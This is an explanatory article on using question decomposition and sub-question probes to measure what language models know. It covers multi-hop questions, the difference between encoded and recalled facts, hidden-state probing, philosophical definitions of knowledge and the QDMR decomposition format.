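# Breaking complex questions into simpler ones to find out what a language model knows

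## Why evaluators break complex questions into simpler ones

Question decomposition means breaking a complex question into simpler ones whose answers together settle it. A question is complex if its answer depends on several facts, or on several linguistic conditions such as a comparison, a negation, a count or a description in place of a name. Researchers use decomposition on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly to diagnose errors. When a model gets a complex question wrong, its answers to simpler questions may show what it knows and where it made its mistake.

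*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reprints a complex question from FRAMES, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with reference answers). The user asks for the name of a future wife whose first name is that of the fifteenth US first lady's mother and whose surname is the maiden name of the second assassinated president's mother. The answer is Jane Ballou. Jane was the mother of Harriet Lane, who acted as hostess for her unmarried uncle James Buchanan, the fifteenth president. Ballou was the maiden name of the mother of James Garfield, the second president to be assassinated.

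DeepSeek gave its model the relevant Wikipedia articles along with the question. Without them, the model would have to answer closed-book, using only what it had retained from its training text. That information is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose that a model, working closed-book, answers "Eliza Ballou". It may not have known the name of Harriet Lane's mother and guessed. It may have mistaken the fifteenth first lady for Mary Todd Lincoln, the wife of the sixteenth president, whose mother was also named Eliza. Or it might have correctly identified Garfield's mother, Eliza Ballou, but given her full name when only her surname was needed. An evaluator who only marks the answer wrong can't tell which of these errors the model made.

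### What one wrong answer can hide

Even the simplest of these explanations, that the model did not know the name, could mean two things. The name may be missing from the model's parameters, or it may be stored there but the model did not recall it when asked the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

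One study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it learned the fact, and counts an encoded fact as recalled if the model produces it in answer to an ordinary question. In tests on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. So an evaluator who blames missing knowledge when a strong model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong will usually be mistaken. This may not hold for obscure facts from other sources.

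A model can also misread the question. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had an OpenAI model translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Their best method left 13 failures, seven of which came from treating "after" as "and". In the example they print, the model misunderstood only the word "after". It translated both halves of the command correctly but put them in the wrong order.

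A complex question also requires a model to combine facts. *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,315 questions that a curious person might really ask, such as whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. That question requires evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B received all the evidence for each question, they scored about ten points higher than when they answered from memory, but still reached only about 59% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing items. Missing facts therefore explained only part of the failure. The length of the documents may explain some of the rest, and both models date from 2024.

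A model may also be marked wrong because of a grading error. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, first graded by exact match and found that this counted "1986 to 2013" as an error because the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". Many evaluators now use a second language model to judge whether two answers agree, as Wolfson and colleagues did, but they warn that such a judge can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In the future-wife question, the reference answer itself may be disputed. Lists of first ladies differ because some presidents had more than one hostess, so a model that counted from another list could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

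Some evaluators try to sort out these causes without breaking up the question. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), a judge model compares a failed answer with a correct one from a stronger reasoner and attributes the failure to reasoning, knowledge or both, or marks it as unclear. This verdict is an informed guess based on one failed answer, since nobody questions the model further. In *FinEval-KR* (2025), which covers financial problems, the evaluators supply the knowledge that seemed to be missing and let the model try again. They attribute the first error to a lack of knowledge if the model now succeeds, and to weak reasoning if it repeats the faulty step. This tests the model directly, but it cannot distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it failed to recall, because supplying the fact fixes either problem.

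### Sub-questions, hops and bridge entities

Decomposition puts the parts of the question to the model one by one. For the future wife, the sub-questions might run:

1. Who was the fifteenth first lady of the United States?
2. What was her mother's first name?
3. Who was the second US president to die by assassination?
4. What was his mother's maiden name?

The decomposition is the ordered set of sub-questions together with the rule for combining their answers (here, joining the second answer to the fourth). Each sub-question can serve as a probe, a question that an evaluator puts to a model to find out whether it knows one particular thing. If the model that said "Eliza Ballou" answers the first probe with "Mary Todd Lincoln", the evaluator has probably found the source of the error. If it answers all four correctly, the error more likely lies in how it read the original question or combined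 the answers.

A hop is a step from a known thing to a fact about it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the two-hop example of the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The first hop goes from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name but which has to be identified before the second hop can begin. The future-wife question contains two such chains side by side, with Harriet Lane and James Garfield as their bridge entities.

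*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways an evaluator can present a complex question and its sub-questions to a model. In direct answering, the model gets only the complex question. In assistive answering, it sees the complex question with all the sub-questions and answers them in one response. In incremental answering, which others call factored decomposition, it gets each sub-question in a separate call, without the original question. The sub-questions can be worded identically in the last two arrangements, but the model has far more information when it sees them all at once.

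### Better answers, checkable reasoning and measurement

Most work on decomposition aims to improve a model's answers. The best-known related method is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few problems with worked solutions. In one, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution first works out that the cans hold six balls, then adds five to get eleven. Given such examples, large models wrote out their own steps and solved many more problems.

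In Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompting, the model first lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, with the earlier solutions in the prompt. This raised accuracy on the hardest version of the command-translation test from about 16% to 99.7%. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead broke up 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand. Given the simpler questions, models corrected more than 60% of the errors they had made on the originals.

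Other researchers want reasoning that a person can check. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that a chain of thought can show how a model might have reached its answer, though they acknowledged that it does not fully reveal the computation behind it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether using sub-questions makes written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects what determined the answer. In one test, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. The answer changed 9.6% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought and 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

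The remaining use of decomposition, and the subject of everything that follows, is to measure what the model knows. Measurement is easy to confuse with trying to get better answers, because the prompts can look the same. Any help that decomposition gives the model is welcome when the goal is a right answer, but an evaluator who wants to measure the model's knowledge has to prevent that help or at least keep track of it.

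The sub-question "What was the first name of Harriet Lane's mother?" names a bridge entity that the original question left the model to identify. If the evaluator then asks the whole question in the same conversation, the model can take Harriet Lane's name from the sub-question, so a correct answer no longer shows that it could have identified her itself. This is an example of leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the model through the wording or order of the sub-questions. Least-to-most prompting passes such information along by design, since each new prompt contains the earlier sub-questions and their solutions. This works very well for solving problems but makes it hard to test the later steps on their own.

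*Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2022) splits a question about American football (who caught the touchdown for the fewest yards) into three steps: list the yards, take the fewest, and name the player. The system adds these steps to the original question as guidance, which raised one small model's F1 score from 37.9 to 39.6. It doesn't answer the steps, so it produces no sub-answers that an evaluator could use to measure what the model knows.

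An earlier sub-answer can hurt later steps as well as help them. Patel and colleagues found that most of the failures that remained after decomposition began with one wrong sub-answer, which led to errors in the later steps. If a model says the fifteenth first lady was Mary Todd Lincoln, and the next sub-question asks for Mary Todd Lincoln's mother, the reply doesn't show whether the model knows who the mother of Harriet Lane, the correct first lady, was. Unlike someone who is looking for the answer, an evaluator usually knows the right name and can put it in the next sub-question regardless of what the model said before, as Tang and colleagues did.

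### From fill-in-the-blank tests to reasoning models

Researchers were measuring the facts stored in language models before chain-of-thought prompting. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences with a gap, such as one about Dante's birthplace, and counted a fact as known if the model could fill the gap. In the same years, researchers in reading comprehension, where a system gets a passage along with the question, were splitting questions into single-hop questions. In 2020, Tang and colleagues used such sub-questions to test the systems themselves. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting followed in 2022, as did *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022), in which the model alternates between asking one simple question and answering it. From late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and then *DeepSeek-R1*, developers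 began to train models to reason at length by default, which is now commonly called thinking.

That last change removed much of the original reason for decomposing questions. In tests by Madhwal and colleagues, assistive answering raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, from 31.7% to 58.5% on one set of multi-hop questions. GPT-5.1 gained only 3.2 points on the same set, and incremental answering lowered its score by 7.8 points on a harder one. They conclude that for the strongest models the value of decomposition has moved from "intervention to inspection". Researchers have also started to inspect the decompositions themselves. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) compared models' decompositions with reference ones and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of the reference steps, against 69% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

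### The inference and its converse

When a model can answer the sub-questions of a complex question, evaluators infer that it has the knowledge the complex question needs. This inference assumes that the sub-questions require the same knowledge as the original, and a small mistake in rewording can make that false. For example, changing "the fifteenth first lady" to "the wife of the fifteenth president" produces a question with no answer, since Buchanan never married. The inference also assumes that the model drew the sub-answers from its parameters rather than from the prompt.

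Even where both assumptions hold, a model can have the knowledge and fail to use it. Madhwal and colleagues checked every decomposition by hand to ensure that correct sub-answers would lead to the correct final answer. On the hardest of their six benchmarks, direct and decomposed answers still agreed only 59.7% of the time, even among the most accurate models. Researchers use the term "compositionality gap", which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) credits to Press and colleagues, for cases where a model answers every sub-question correctly but gets the full question wrong. The gap can be wide when a model cannot write out its steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that under this condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o successfully combined single facts only 8.4% and 7.6% of the time.

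The converse inference is that a model that answers the complex question correctly also knows the answers to its sub-questions. Evaluators rely on this, mostly without saying so, whenever they take a high score on multi-hop questions as proof that a model went through the hops. Tang and colleagues tested the inference on three reading systems. Among the complex questions that each system answered correctly, it got at least one sub-question wrong in 50–60% of cases, or in 38–49% under more lenient grading. Those systems are long obsolete, but a current model can also answer a complex question correctly without knowing the answers to its sub-questions. For example, it may have seen the FRAMES question and its answer in its training text, in which case answering "Jane Ballou" would be no evidence that it had ever heard of Harriet Lane.

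## What it means for a language model to know a fact

To say whether a model knows who Harriet Lane's mother was, an evaluator first needs to define what counts as knowing it. If the evaluator asks the question once and marks the answer, the result can depend on the wording, on whether the model reasons first, and on chance, since chatbots choose their words partly at random. A definition used to map a model's knowledge has to account for all three.

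### Why one prompt is not enough

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, showed that a model's answer can depend on the wording of the prompt. They gave BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in sentences, the words "DirectX is developed by" followed by a gap. BERT ranked Intel first and the correct answer, Microsoft, second. Changing "developed" to "created" put Microsoft first. One failed prompt therefore can't show that a model lacks a fact, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

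They tried to raise that bound with other prompts, some collected from Wikipedia and some made by paraphrasing. Across 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's religion or native language, the smaller version of BERT scored 31.1% with the handwritten prompts of Petroni and colleagues, 34.1% with the best single replacement for each kind of fact, and 39.6% when answers from several prompts were combined, with more weight on the reliable prompts. The score was 52.6% when a fact counted if any one of the prompts worked. Some tiny changes mattered, such as replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about athletes' positions, which raised accuracy by 23 points.

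These scores can also be too high. The answer was French for more than half of the people in the native-language set, and a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0% overall. A prompt that makes the model favor common answers can thus raise the score without drawing out any more facts. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this early work, warns that prompts tuned on sample facts may do this. Counting a fact as known when any one of dozens of prompts works has a similar problem, because each prompt is another chance to guess right. So the score from a single prompt is a lower bound on what the model knows only if the right answers aren't guesses.

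### Encoded and known

Calderon and colleagues, whose work on the Oasis example came up earlier, guard against both errors with two definitions, a lenient one for whether a model has stored a fact and a strict one for whether it knows it. They put each question to the model eight times, and a second model marks the responses. The question grade is the share of correct responses among those that are clearly right or wrong:

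g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Vague or evasive answers don't count. If a model gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four vague ones, its grade is 3/4, or 0.75.

A fact counts as encoded if the model's grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the text in which the model probably learned it. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first task, the model has to continue the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, it receives the same text, but a question asking for the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence. Thinking is switched off for both tasks, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored.

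A model knows the fact if the grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four questions asked without the article. Two questions ask for the bassist. Calderon and colleagues call this the direct order because the article names the band first. The other two reverse the order and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of another group, Friends Again. In each order, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased as someone might ask it in conversation.

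The definition of encoding uses "some" because success on one task is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. A model is unlikely to produce a hard-to-guess name repeatedly unless the name is in its parameters. Failure on one task is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing, since a chatbot may continue the article with some other true detail. The definition of knowing uses "every" because someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded. If one success were enough, a model could count as knowing a fact that it gives only when the wording happens to help.

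If a model must answer every question about a fact correctly to count as knowing it, the result depends on how many questions the evaluator asks. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would be counted as knowing about 66% of facts on a four-question test and 35% on a ten-question test. The share of facts known is therefore only comparable between models that were asked the same questions.

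### Five profiles and what they showed

With these definitions, Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five profiles. To do this, they built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from the introductions of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Gemini-2.5-Pro picked out names, dates and other items that the preceding text determined but did not reveal, wrote questions about them, and used web search to remove questions with more than one defensible answer. That left 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions, and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. Thirteen models answered with and without thinking, producing about 4.5 million responses.

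The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models. Gemma3 is a family of Google models with downloadable weights. The two shown here have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Not encoded, and not known even with thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
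| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without thinking but had not encoded it. Calderon and colleagues attributed this sixth combination to noise.

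The small Gemma model mostly lacks the facts. The larger one has stored far more but also has more than twice as many recall failures, so in this family storage grew faster than recall. The best models had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they didn't know directly, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored.

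Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking narrowed that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

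Reversing a question also made facts harder to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the article's order and 74% when asked in reverse. Earlier researchers had named this weakness the "reversal curse", and many took it to mean that models learn a link in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because in multiple choice the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The one example they print suggests this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The reversed question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again as the musicians' former band, then includes it among the four possible answers. A model can rule out that option without knowing anything about Bobby Paterson. If many of the wrong options are like this, the reversed questions may be easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

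The reversal results affect the figure of a quarter to a third, because a fact that GPT-5 always gets right in the article's order, but not backwards, counts as one it cannot recall. By this strict definition, GPT-5 without thinking fails to recall about 35% of the facts it has encoded, compared with about 17% if only the article's order matters. A complex question usually needs each fact in only one direction. To answer the future-wife question, a model needs to recall the maiden name of James Garfield's mother, but it doesn't need to be able to say which president's mother was born a Ballou.

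The most serious objection to these results is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in their training text and other websites copy widely. Even if a model has encoded 98% of these facts, we learn little about what it has stored from court records, trade manuals or local newspapers. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this. They narrowed the sample further by keeping only facts with a single clear answer in both directions, and one check on the paired questions removed nearly a third of the remaining facts. The encoding tasks can also be hard to apply in practice, because they need the text from which the model learned the fact, or something close to it, and an evaluator who starts from a user's question may not have that.

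Two other concerns, the cutoff and the grader, matter less. When Calderon and colleagues raised the somewhat arbitrary cutoff from 0.5 to 0.99, the best models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did the grading and might have favored the Gemini models, but a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

### Guesses, inferences and half-known facts

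A definition of knowledge should exclude lucky guesses, and how well it does so depends on its threshold. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ask each question seven times and count the fact as known if the model is right at least once. They then grade known facts by how often the right answer appears, so a lucky guess at least gets a lower grade. But a model that picks at random among four plausible answers has about an 87% chance of being right at least once in seven tries. Calderon and colleagues require the model to be right on more than half of eight tries for all four of their questions. The same guessing model has about a 3% chance of doing that on any one question.

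Asking a question repeatedly doesn't reveal that a model is guessing if its guess stays the same. A model that associates French-sounding names with speaking French will answer "French" eight times out of eight, and for most people with such names it will be right. Consistency isn't a sign of truth either, as Fang and Tang found that stronger models were also more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. The best protection against guesses is to choose facts that are hard to guess, as WikiProfile tries to do. Reversing the question also helps, because associating French names with the language isn't enough to identify a particular French speaker.

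An inferred answer is harder to classify. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that has never stored where Oasis played their first gig. It might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and infer that the gig was there. This would be "inference without encoding", a profile that covered at most about 3% of facts in any model. Whether to call it knowledge is partly a matter of taste, but an evaluator should distinguish it from recall, because the same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a Manchester band that started somewhere else. The definitions don't always allow this distinction, because a model that has encoded a fact but gives it only after thinking has the same profile whether it retrieved the fact or inferred it.

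A model may pick out a fact in multiple choice but never produce it. Under Calderon and colleagues' definitions, this is neither encoding nor knowledge, with good reason, since a model can use other facts to rule out wrong options. For example, the wrong options for Love and Money's bassist include James Grant, the band's singer, and Stuart Kerr, its drummer. A model that knows their roles has only two names left to choose from. Recognition is still a useful hint that the model may have encoded the fact, and an evaluator can follow up with an encoding task.

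Finally, a model may give a fact when a question is phrased one way but not another. If it passes an encoding task, this is a recall failure. This may be less common than it was in BERT's day: Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the bookish and conversational wordings and found no significant difference. But the tests compared overall success rates, so the differences would cancel out if half the affected facts were easier in one wording and half in the other. The result therefore doesn't mean that an evaluator can rely on one wording for any particular fact, especially if the wording is a hastily written sub-question that nobody has checked for ambiguity.

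### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. Another approach uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each step as it processes text. A researcher with access to them can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether an answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study whether models know more than they express.

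They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they collect plausible answers and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write the answer, or to say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores come from the classifier. If K is higher with internal scores than with any external ones, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

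One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, and pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of saying "True" ranked five, and the classifier ranked all eight.

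Across about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, K was on average 40% higher with internal scores than with the best external ones. Among the three models, the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts at answering.

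Later work gives reasons to doubt how much of this is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model said yes every time. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.96 at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" scored 0.89. The model favored "yes" so strongly that its answer never changed, and moving the cutoff between the two words raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

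That explanation doesn't fit *Inside-Out* well, since K depends only on how answers rank and a misplaced cutoff doesn't affect rankings. A more worrying result from Villuri and colleagues is that, when models write their own answers, a classifier given ten features of the visible text did as well as one given hidden states, or better. A classifier trained on labeled answers may learn what right answers tend to look like. The external scores in *Inside-Out* had no such training, so comparing a trained classifier with them can't rule this out.

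Other recent studies also find modest benefits from using a model's hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output improved error detection by between 0.002 and 0.06 on the same scale. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about three percentage points at most. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, so nothing guarantees that the model represents it. By contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a simple model trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length.

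Some hidden knowledge probably exists, but the 40% figure is a shaky measure of it. It comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each question had only one wording. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of what looks hidden may be ordinary recall failure, which a better prompt could fix. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by running the encoding tasks on the facts that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced. Either way, the behavioral definition is more useful to an evaluator who works by asking questions. It can be applied to closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see, and it measures whether the model can supply the fact when a question needs it.

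### What philosophers would ask for

Philosophers have argued about knowledge for much longer, and most of them want more than reliably correct answers. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model:

- Knowledge is true belief, where a belief has to fit with everything that follows from it (Crispin Sartwell).
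- Knowledge is true belief with a justification (Robert Nozick).
- Knowledge is basic and can't be broken down into belief plus something else (Timothy Williamson). For a model, this might mean that the fact sits in some identifiable store of knowledge.
- Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, above all from aiming at the truth (Linda Zagzebski).
- Knowledge is belief that leads to other correct and relevant predictions (J. L. Austin).

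They tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model doesn't know the fact by Sartwell's definition. It does by Nozick's, because it gave sound reasons when asked to explain. It also does by Austin's, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is nearly always right.

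Sartwell's standard looks too strict here. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs if asked unexpectedly, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't know what a platypus is. But the example exposes a gap in the behavioral definition, which tests only a fact and its reverse. A model could answer all four questions about Bobby Paterson correctly and still say that Love and Money was a string quartet. Gekhman and colleagues note the same limitation in their own definition.

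Requiring a belief to be justified is meant to rule out lucky guesses, but it doesn't rule out all of them. Fierro and colleagues describe a well-known type of counterexample, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he is right by luck. This can easily happen with complex questions. A model might mistake the fifteenth first lady for another woman whose mother was also called Jane, and so get the future wife's first name right with a coherent but false explanation.

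Zagzebski's definition deals with such cases by requiring that the belief be true because of how the person arrived at it. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, and found that about 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with this definition. It is among the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer back to reliable training text, or finding out whether the model recalled it or guessed, but they say how to do this is still an open question.

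The same survey asked whether current language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The answers might differ today, because the models of 2024 were much weaker, but part of the disagreement is about what "know" means, which an evaluator doesn't have to settle. In Calderon and colleagues' sense, "GPT-5 knows this fact" means that it answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. A philosopher who denies that models know anything can accept that claim.

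## How a complex question is broken into sub-questions

The tests described so far each cover one fact, such as who formed a band. Users often ask questions that depend on several facts, so an evaluator first has to identify those facts.

### What makes a question complex

Questions can be complex in several ways, and many combine two or three of them:

- A nested description stands in for a name. Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, use the question of where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, who formed his band in Toronto.
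- A conjunction puts two conditions on one answer. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, give this example: "Who co-founded View Askew Productions and produced numerous movies starring Jason Lee?"
- A comparison chooses between named things, as in "Who was born first, Kwok Kin Pong or Edison Chen?" A superlative chooses from a group that the model has to list for itself. One question in MoNaCo, the collection by Wolfson and colleagues, is which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients.
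- Negation and quantifiers such as "every" or "most" also require a complete group. To say what share of US Supreme Court justices did not go to an Ivy League law school, a model has to consider all the justices.
- Counting has the same requirement. A model that forgets William McKinley will say that three US presidents died by assassination, when the number is four.
- A time reference limits the answer to a date or period, as in "the youngest team in the NBA in 2021". It can also be missing where it matters. The reference answer to the Greyhound question is the Toronto Coach Terminal, which closed in 2021.
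- A hidden presupposition is something that the question takes for granted. "In what year did James Buchanan marry?" has no answer, because he never did.
- "Why" and "should" questions depend on judgments about causes or values as well as on facts. Examples are "Why did Oasis break up?" and "Should I learn French or Spanish?"

The complexity of a question's wording is separate from the difficulty of the facts needed to answer it. The Nobel question is short, but answering it takes evidence from 871 Wikipedia pages. MoNaCo's questions average 14.5 words, against 17.5 in HotpotQA, a well-known set of two-hop questions, yet they require far more steps. "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" contains a nested description, but any current model can supply both facts. "Who played bass in Love and Money?" is simply worded, but many models would fail to answer it correctly.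 If a model does worse on complex questions, an evaluator therefore needs to check whether those questions also involve more obscure facts.

### A decomposition as a small program

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, treat a decomposition as a short program written in ordinary English. They call their format QDMR, for Question Decomposition Meaning Representation. Each step performs one operation and can refer to the result of an earlier step by its number. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes:

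1. Return Colorado
2. Return border states of #1
3. Return the number of #2

The last step always returns the answer to the whole question. QDMR has 13 operations, most of which take one or more sets of things and return another set or a number. These are the main ones:

| Operation | What it returns | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The things that a phrase names | Return papers |
| Filter | The members of a set that meet a condition | Return #1 from Toronto |
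| Project | Whatever has a given relation to the members of a set | Return the head coach of #1 |
| Aggregate | A count, sum, average, maximum or minimum | Return the number of #2 |
| Group | A separate count or other aggregate for each member | Return the number of #2 for each #1 |
| Superlative | The members with the highest or lowest value | Return #2 where #3 is highest |
| Comparative | The members whose value passes a limit | Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 |
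| Intersection | What two sets have in common | Return parties in both #2 and #3 |
| Discard | One set without the members of another | Return #1 besides #2 |

The other four operations join sets, sort them, test whether something is true, and do arithmetic. Most kinds of complexity correspond to an operation. For example, a nested description becomes a chain of projections, and a negation becomes a discard. To find the professors who don't canoe, one lists the professors, lists those who canoe, and removes the second group from the first. There is no operation for weighing causes or values.

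Wolfson and colleagues paid 64 crowd workers to decompose questions about databases, images and texts. The resulting dataset, BREAK, has 83,978 decompositions. Workers saw only the question, and they could use only its words (in any grammatical form), 66 common words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. This rule was meant to keep the wording consistent, but it also makes it hard for a worker to reveal the name of a bridge entity. Experts checked 500 decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. In one incorrect decomposition, the question was about private institutions founded after 1990, but the steps returned every institution that was either private or founded after 1990.

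QDMR's smallest steps are often poor tests of what a model knows. "Return Colorado", for example, tests nothing because the original question already contains the name. For questions about texts, BREAK therefore also has "high-level" decompositions, which merge some of the steps. One begins with "Return the actress that played Pearl Gallagher on the TV sitcom Different Strokes", which combines a selection with two filters. An evaluator will usually want steps of this size because each is a question a person could sensibly ask.

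A later version of the format gives each answer a variable name and a type, such as a list or a single piece of text. Madhwal and colleagues illustrate it with the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. In slightly simplified form, their program is:

1. answer_1 (list): Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
2. answer_2 (list): What is the capital city of {answer_1}?
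3. answer_3 (text): Which is the northernmost city among {answer_2}?

The braces mark where an earlier answer goes. The example's question asks for a country, but the last step returns a capital city, so the program needs a fourth step to find which country that city belongs to.

The answer type declared for each step can determine whether a decomposition works. For example, Kevin Smith and Scott Mosier founded View Askew Productions. If each step allows only one name, a model might answer "Kevin Smith" when asked who co-founded the company and "Scott Mosier" when asked who produced films with Jason Lee. Both answers are right, but they have no name in common, so the program returns nothing. Declaring both answers as lists avoids this.

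### A nested and a parallel question, line by line

Written in the typed form, the Greyhound question has three steps:

1. performer (text): Who performed the album *Darlings*? Answer: Kevin Drew.
2. city (text): In which city did {performer} form his band? Answer: Toronto.
3. station (text): Where do Greyhound buses leave from in {city}? Answer: the Toronto Coach Terminal.

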